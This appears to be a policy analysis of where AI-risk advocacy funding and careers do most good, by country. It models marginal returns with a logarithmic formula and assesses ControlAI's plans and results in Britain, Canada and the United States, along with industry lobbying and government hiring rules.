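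The case is strongest for engineered disease. In 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, one of the largest cities in the world, and Nigerian health workers traced the contacts and stopped the outbreak at 20 cases. If they had failed, the virus could have spread much further. A country that can contain an outbreak like this reduces the danger from a biological attack for everyone, even if its officials know nothing about frontier AI.

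Long timelines also strengthen the case for low- and middle-income countries, because populous ones could take a treaty over its membership threshold and may one day host large data centres. Some already matter, such as Malaysia, which has large data centres, and India, which has the population that the middle-power treaty would need.

Starting this work carelessly carries risks. A government that hears for the first time that AI will change the world may decide to build more of it. Clumsy early advocates can put officials off the subject for years. The best people a programme trains may also leave for AI companies abroad, where some of them will make models more capable.

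### The order under each assumption

The table is based on analysis rather than measurement. Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others open. The second column lists the places that matter most in that case, roughly in order, and the third lists those that lose the most importance compared with the other cases.

| Assumption | Matter most | Lose most |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses experts before 2029 | United States, China, United Kingdom, Taiwan | India, EU (except for powers already in force) |
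| AI surpasses experts after 2035 | United States, China, EU, India | United Kingdom |
| One American developer is far ahead | United States, then China as a possible thief or attacker | EU, other middle powers |
| American and Chinese developers are close | United States, China, chip-making states | Countries with neither developers nor chips |
| Several countries host frontier developers | United States, China, the new hosts (perhaps France, Canada or Japan) | Countries that rely on influence in Washington |
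| Loss of control is the main danger | United States, China, then the EU and United Kingdom | Nigeria and others without influence over developers |
| Cyberattacks with open-weight models are the main danger | China, United States, then rich countries with exposed infrastructure | Chip-making states |
| Engineered disease is the main danger | United States, China, then every country with capable laboratories or weak disease surveillance | Chip-making states |
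| War between states is the main danger | United States, China, Taiwan, other nuclear-armed states | Countries whose main strength is market rules |

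## From a ranking to money and people

The United States is first or second under every assumption in the table above, but influence alone doesn't determine where the next grant would do most good. Funders tend to pay for the best projects in a place first, so later grants there usually achieve less. For example, a tenth policy institute in Washington would compete with the other nine for the same officials' time, while a first one in Ottawa would not.

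### The value of the next dollar

Suppose that every doubling of spending in a country has the same effect. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. A logarithm describes this pattern:

reduction in risk = influence × responsiveness × ln(spending)

Influence here means how much the risk would fall if the government did everything the funder wanted. Responsiveness is how far the government moves in that direction when spending rises by a given percentage. The value of one more dollar is the slope of the curve:

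value of the next dollar = influence × responsiveness ÷ spending so far

In these terms, tractability equals responsiveness divided by spending. A neglected country is therefore more tractable than a crowded one that is equally responsive.

Dickens, who reviewed AI advocacy for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses the same rule of thumb to compare causes but says only that it may hold. Nobody has measured the curve for AI policy.

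Take two invented countries that are equally responsive. Country A could remove 70 percent of the risk and country B could remove 5 percent.

| | Influence | Spent so far | Value of the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.70 | $100 million | 0.0070 |
| Country B | 0.05 | $2 million | 0.0250 |
| Country B, if its influence is really 0.005 | 0.005 | $2 million | 0.0025 |

A has 14 times as much influence as B, but the next dollar does 3.6 times as much good in B. Each extra dollar achieves less as spending in B rises, and when that spending reaches about $7 million, an extra dollar does equal good in either country. After that, the funder should give A $14 for every $1 that goes to B.

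The benefit of B over A is smaller than the first comparison suggests. Over the whole $5 million it takes to reach that point, the money does about 1.8 times as much good in B as it would in A.

The last row shows that if B's influence is really 0.005, the next dollar should go to A, and B already has more than it should. The answer changes once B's influence falls below 0.014. A funder can at least try to add up other people's grants, but nobody can look up a country's influence, and it is easy to get it wrong by a factor of ten. People who have studied Canada, for example, disagree about whether its influence over frontier AI is small or practically zero.

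Responsiveness matters just as much. If B's influence is 0.005 but its government is four times as responsive as A's, the next dollar should go to B instead.

### Where the formula fails

**Thresholds.** A few thousand dollars cannot pay for an advocate, but the formula gives an infinite value to the first dollar in a country where nobody has spent anything. Following it would mean funding Liechtenstein before Washington. Returns can also rise before they fall. If a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, the money that wins the sixtieth vote is worth far more than the money that won the thirtieth. Returns on the middle-power treaty follow the same pattern. A funder close to a threshold should concentrate money instead of spreading it.

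**Backlash.** Some spending makes policy worse, which the formula can represent only as negative responsiveness. Leicht thinks European campaigns to constrain American companies have had this effect. Safety groups in Washington also face attacks over their funding. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, told conservative readers that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Politicians who want to dismiss those warnings can now call them a company's marketing.

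Dickens is less worried about backlash. Research suggests that peaceful protests increase public support, so Dickens reasons that milder advocacy probably doesn't backfire either, while admitting that there is no direct evidence for this. But Dickens thinks telling people that AI is important has historically encouraged them to build it. That mistake would be most dangerous in the most influential countries, because an American president who learns that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon can order a crash programme, whereas a Canadian prime minister can do little with the same information.

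**Effects of one country on another.** Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that A copies a policy which B adopts. That adds 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014 to B's influence, which equals the break-even value. Even if B had no other influence, this small chance of being copied would be enough to justify spending the next dollar there. But a 2 percent chance is hard to check, and there is little evidence so far that American lawmakers have copied foreign rules on frontier AI.

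### ControlAI's plan for $50 million a year

ControlAI's plan from April 2026 is a useful test because it specifies where the staff would work. The group currently has a much smaller budget. With $50 million a year, Miotti and colleagues would divide the work as follows:

| Place | Planned work |
|---|---|
| US Congress | About 18 full-time advocates |
| US state legislatures | About 6 staff, in a few priority states |
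| United Kingdom | More than three times the current effort |
| Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the EU institutions | In each, an effort as large as the current British one |
| Advertising | 60 percent of spending in the United States |

The British effort consists of about three advocates, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. The plan therefore implies roughly 9 advocates in Britain, 18 across the other six places and 24 in the United States, so slightly more than half would work outside the United States.

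Under the formula, spending should end up proportional to influence times responsiveness. Giving the United States eight times as many advocates as Canada would be right if the United States scored eight times as high. The gap in influence alone is probably much larger than that, so ControlAI needs some other reason to favour Canada. Two plausible reasons are that Canadian politicians may be more responsive and that other groups have already spent far more in Washington.

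Lawmakers are easier to meet in Canada. ControlAI's one employee there met nearly seven times as many lawmakers per month of work as its American staff did, by lgonza's figures, or about four times as many by those of Miotti and colleagues. Briefing a member of Congress would therefore have to be worth four to seven times as much as briefing a Canadian lawmaker to be the better use of time. That is not a demanding requirement, because Congress, unlike the Canadian Parliament, can bind OpenAI.

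The advertising plan depends on similar trade-offs. Miotti and colleagues expect to buy about 2 billion views of their ads in the United States, ten times the current number. That is seven or eight per adult, roughly the minimum they think people need to remember a message. They would probably target a smaller group or selected states instead. They expect ads to be cheaper abroad, so spending the other 40 percent of the money in three G7 countries could achieve about as much there as the 60 percent does in the United States.

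### Results in Britain

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 British lawmakers had signed its statement describing superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. lgonza reports that ControlAI's staff met politicians who did not already support the campaign, and about half of them then signed.

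To judge whether this is impressive, lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. Three of them had similar aims of winning over national politicians:

| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | Supporters per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 lawmakers | 16 months | 94 | No law so far |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | Contributed to the 2016 referendum |
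| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | No law so far |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI recruited supporters quickly for a team of three working on an unfamiliar subject. The comparison with the Big Ask is rough, because MPs in the Big Ask only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion, and 32 of ControlAI's supporters sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which do not control national security. lgonza also has a declared conflict of interest, because the comparison comes from members of the Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

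The Big Ask had two advantages that ControlAI lacks. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the campaign. This suggests that a few good advocates can win signatures, but changing the law takes a larger movement.

Some signatories have also backed legislation. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment that would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Andy Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help.

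In the same letter, Burnham was asked to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. By the end of November he was using it to promote the Manchester Compact, which is much weaker than a ban. The campaign may have helped, but Burnham also had advice from the AI Security Institute and a summer of accidents to respond to, so ControlAI cannot confidently claim much of the credit.

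Luciana Berger, the peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models" (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). She meant this as a reason for Britain to act, but it is also a reason to doubt how much a British ban would achieve on its own.

### Results in Canada and the United States

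Samuel Buteau runs ControlAI's work in Canada by himself. He was an AI safety scientist at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and writes online as Ishual. According to *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), he had briefed over 135 Canadian lawmakers by late November 2026, nearly a third of the national Parliament. More than 40 parliamentarians publicly support the campaign.

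They support a stronger statement than the British one. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada asks the government to negotiate an international agreement prohibiting superintelligent AI, with a system to verify compliance. One MP signed for the whole Bloc Québécois, a party that represents Quebec's interests.

ControlAI says two committees in each chamber of Canada's Parliament have heard from it. Connor Leahy, its US director, advised preventing the development of superintelligence on Canadian soil, according to the House of Commons record. Canada would give up little by doing this, since no Canadian company is close to building superintelligence. Negotiating with Washington would be much harder, and the public support of 40 parliamentarians doesn't show whether the government would try.

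The United States seems to differ less in progress than in the number of briefings. On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Sobel introduced his bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one that would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in November makes passage slightly more likely, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

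The US and the UK each have a bill to ban superintelligence that the executive opposes. The US has much more influence, so if Washington is only slightly harder to persuade than London, the next advocate should go to Washington, unless it already has far more advocates than London.

### A 10 percent chance

Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10 percent chance of achieving an international ban, and that $500 million would give it about 30 percent. They say these probabilities were "produced mostly by gut feeling". Two of them guessed separately and got similar answers, but colleagues who share a plan and a view of politics are likely to make the same mistakes.

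They do list six barriers that the campaign would have to overcome:

- keeping a good internal culture while growing very fast
- buying at least as much publicity per dollar as they expect
- showing that the approach works at this scale, and raising more money if a ban takes more than a year
- making the issue one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries
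- getting governments to act on the right understanding of the danger
- turning this into a ban that the major powers enforce, or that a strong enough coalition can impose

If each step depends on the previous ones, the chances multiply. An overall chance of 10 percent requires an average of about 68 percent per step, while 50 percent per step gives 1.6 percent overall. A 68 percent chance seems reasonable for the first two steps but very optimistic for the last one, so 10 percent is probably too high.

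The estimated chance of success is also for a campaign that spends $50 million a year for a few years, so the total cost could be $150 million or more. Even a much lower chance could justify that cost if the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. The estimate is less useful for choosing between countries, because Miotti and colleagues do not give separate chances for a campaign only in the United States and one across the G7.

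Their figures imply falling returns. The first $50 million a year buys 10 percentage points, or one point per $5 million. The next $450 million buys another 20 points, or one point per $22.5 million.

### How much of the growth belongs in the United States

One critic of the plan argued that at least 90 percent of ControlAI's growth should be in the United States, and perhaps more than 100 percent, which would mean shrinking elsewhere. In the critic's view, a ban will happen only if the United States leads it. The critic thought Britain or Canada would be very unlikely to win over the United States by setting an example, because Congress mostly derides the EU's AI Act and American voters ignore foreign events other than wars.

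ControlAI replied that the United States would already get most of the advertising and the largest increase in policy staff. It argued that a ban needs support from more than one country, and that two or three highly motivated middle powers could start negotiations before the United States took over. Foreign campaigns might also build popular support in the United States, even if they didn't impress members of Congress. ControlAI wants to try many countries because nobody knows which will respond.

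The critic has a strong argument about thresholds. Without American support, a ban would depend on an improbable coalition, so ControlAI should make sure its American campaign is large enough before it spreads its money across the G7. But even if the United States should get 90 percent of all spending, it shouldn't necessarily get 90 percent of any increase. In the invented example, A already has 98 percent of the total and should end up with 93 percent, so B gets all of the next $5 million.

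Counting only ControlAI's staff supports the critic, because in spring 2026 only about one of its six or so advocates was in the United States. But so many people at other safety organisations work in Washington that counting everyone's staff would support ControlAI.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Ten percent of a $50 million budget is $5 million, roughly what Miotti and colleagues say it would cost to place at least one advocate in many additional countries. ControlAI could accept the critic's split and still run tests in most of the G20. It would have to give up the larger teams and the advertising outside the United States, at least until one of those tests went well.

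### What funders spend by country

A funder who wants to use the formula needs to know how much others already spend in each country, but no reliable figures exist. The biggest funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), publishes a list of grants with their recipients and topics, but readers can't tell from a grant's recipient which government the work is meant to influence. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, reports a worldwide total of $266 million directed to reducing AI risk since 2018, about two-thirds of it in the first half of 2026.

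Sorting grants by the recipient's address would be misleading. The Centre for the Governance of AI is based in Britain, but it planned a larger presence in Washington for 2026, and people from its programmes have gone to the US Senate as well as the UK AI Security Institute. Suppose a British organisation receives $10 million and spends $6 million on research that anyone can use, $2.5 million on Washington and $1.5 million on London. Counting the whole grant as British would make Britain look almost seven times as crowded as it is, and the formula would undervalue the next dollar there by the same factor.

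The lists also leave out private grants and many individual donations, and they can count the same money twice when one funder gives to another. They mix policy work with technical research, such as a Berkeley researcher's work on better ways to test models, which is not spending on influencing the US government.

Washington appears to get by far the most money for policy work. A single $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, larger than ControlAI's proposed yearly budget, launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology there in 2019. ControlAI had one employee in Canada and one in Germany when it published *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In two months, the number of lawmakers briefed in those countries rose from about 50 to more than 100, as one would expect where few others have tried.

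The type of work may matter as much as the country. Dickens's quick estimate is that efforts to get safety policies adopted receive less than a tenth of the money that goes to research. Another estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, is that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. Washington could therefore have plenty of reports about AI and still be short of people who draft bills and talk to lawmakers. A funder should divide by the amount already spent on the specific kind of work. An American advocacy grant could then look much better than it would if the funder divided by the total spent on all American policy work.

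### Industry's money

The formula leaves out what opponents spend. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Major AI companies also sharply increased their spending on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, when companies faced criticism from both parties, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

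Safety advocates spent tens of millions on candidates in the same elections (International Business Times, *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions*, 2026). One group, Public First Action, started a $15 million project to win over Republicans and other conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

Some of the industry's money supports regulation. Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total includes contributions from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. Treating the whole sum as opposition to regulation would therefore exaggerate the imbalance.

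Opposition changes how quickly returns fall. Suppose policy depends on the safety side's share of all political spending, and that its opponents spend $180 million.

| Safety side's spending | Its share | Gain from another $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2.7% | 0.52 percentage points |
| $50 million | 21.7% | 0.34 percentage points |

Under the earlier formula, a tenfold rise in spending cuts the value of the next dollar by 90 percent, but here that value falls by only about a third. If American politics works more like this, funders could spend much more in the United States before the field becomes crowded, which supports ControlAI's critic.

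The industry's groups did poorly in November despite their money, perhaps because voters already disliked their positions. A dollar probably goes further when spent on a popular position, so the safety side's share of spending understates its chances.

The industry lobbies in other countries too. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the technology department alone, more than all non-industry groups combined. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI was focusing on ordinary members of Parliament. But ministers decide what the government supports, which may be why signatures from so many lawmakers have not yet produced a government bill.

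### Where a person can work

It is easier to donate abroad than to work abroad. A British donor can fund a think tank in Washington (though American law bars foreigners from donating to election campaigns), but a British graduate cannot easily take a job at the Commerce Department. The best country for a person's donations may therefore differ from the best country for their career.

Governments also have different rules about whom they hire:

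| Employer | Who can usually apply | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | American citizens | Security clearance for many jobs involving AI and defence |
| British civil service | British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, and some other Europeans | Several years of residence in Britain for most clearances |
| EU institutions | Citizens of EU countries | Good knowledge of two official EU languages |
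| Chinese government | Chinese citizens | Fluent Mandarin |

Under these rules, an Indian or Nigerian citizen who can legally work in Britain may apply for many civil service jobs there, but has almost no chance of working for an American agency without first becoming a US citizen. After Brexit, British citizens without an EU passport lost access to most permanent jobs at the EU institutions in Brussels.

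Security clearance rules narrow the choice further. The US government grants clearances only to citizens, with few exceptions, and investigators look at an applicant's foreign relatives, contacts and money. That is a reason for people who may want a clearance to hesitate before spending several years in China, where outsiders can do only limited work anyway.

Think tanks, universities and campaign groups can hire foreigners, but the visa may be expensive. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the usual work permit for foreign graduates. Congressional offices can pay some permanent residents, so a foreigner with a green card has more options than one who needs a visa.

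English is enough for much of the work in Brussels, but an adviser in Berlin, Paris or Tokyo has to read draft laws and talk to officials in the local language. That rules out most foreigners, so a German who understands frontier AI may have little competition for a job in Berlin. This gives them a good reason to consider staying, even if Germany's influence is modest.

How much a network matters depends on the job. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament and mostly used cold emails, so new arrivals can reach ordinary lawmakers. Buteau had no background in policy, and his success makes him think many technical people would be good at advocacy. He may be right, but people who tried and failed are less likely to write about it. Getting into a minister's office, or learning early that officials are drafting a rule, depends much more on knowing people.

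Moving also takes time, so the decision depends on timelines. Suppose a British graduate is choosing between London and Washington. A year's work in London is worth 2 units. A good job in Washington is worth 6 a year, but the graduate has only a 40 percent chance of getting one and would otherwise do work worth 1. A year in Washington is therefore worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 on average, except that the first two years achieve nothing, because the graduate has to get a visa, learn how Congress works and meet people.

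| Years before the most important decisions | Value in London | Value in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 24 |

London is the better choice if only five years remain, even though an average year in Washington is worth 50 percent more than one in London once the graduate has settled in. An American who already lives in Washington doesn't need time to settle in and should usually stay there.

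Current career advice, including that of 80,000 Hours, mostly favours Washington for people who can work there. Employers are also shifting towards Washington. GovAI planned to expand in the city, and in the summer of 2026 Coefficient Giving was recruiting there for its work on American AI policy.

People outside the main AI countries often hear two other recommendations. One is technical research on governance, such as how inspectors could verify that a data centre isn't training a banned model. A researcher can do this almost anywhere, and American or Chinese negotiators could use the results wherever they came from. The other is policy work at home, where advocates face fewer lobbyists. They could ask their government to endorse an international ban or to prohibit frontier development on its own territory. A country with no frontier developer would give up little by doing so.

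The research is the safer choice for someone in a country with little influence, because its value doesn't depend on persuading that country's government. Policy work at home is more promising where the government controls something that frontier developers need. The Dutch foreign ministry, which handles export licences for ASML's machines, has to find people who speak Dutch, understand AI chips and can pass a security check. A young engineer in Eindhoven who meets those conditions could do more at the ministry than as one of many applicants for a fellowship in Washington.
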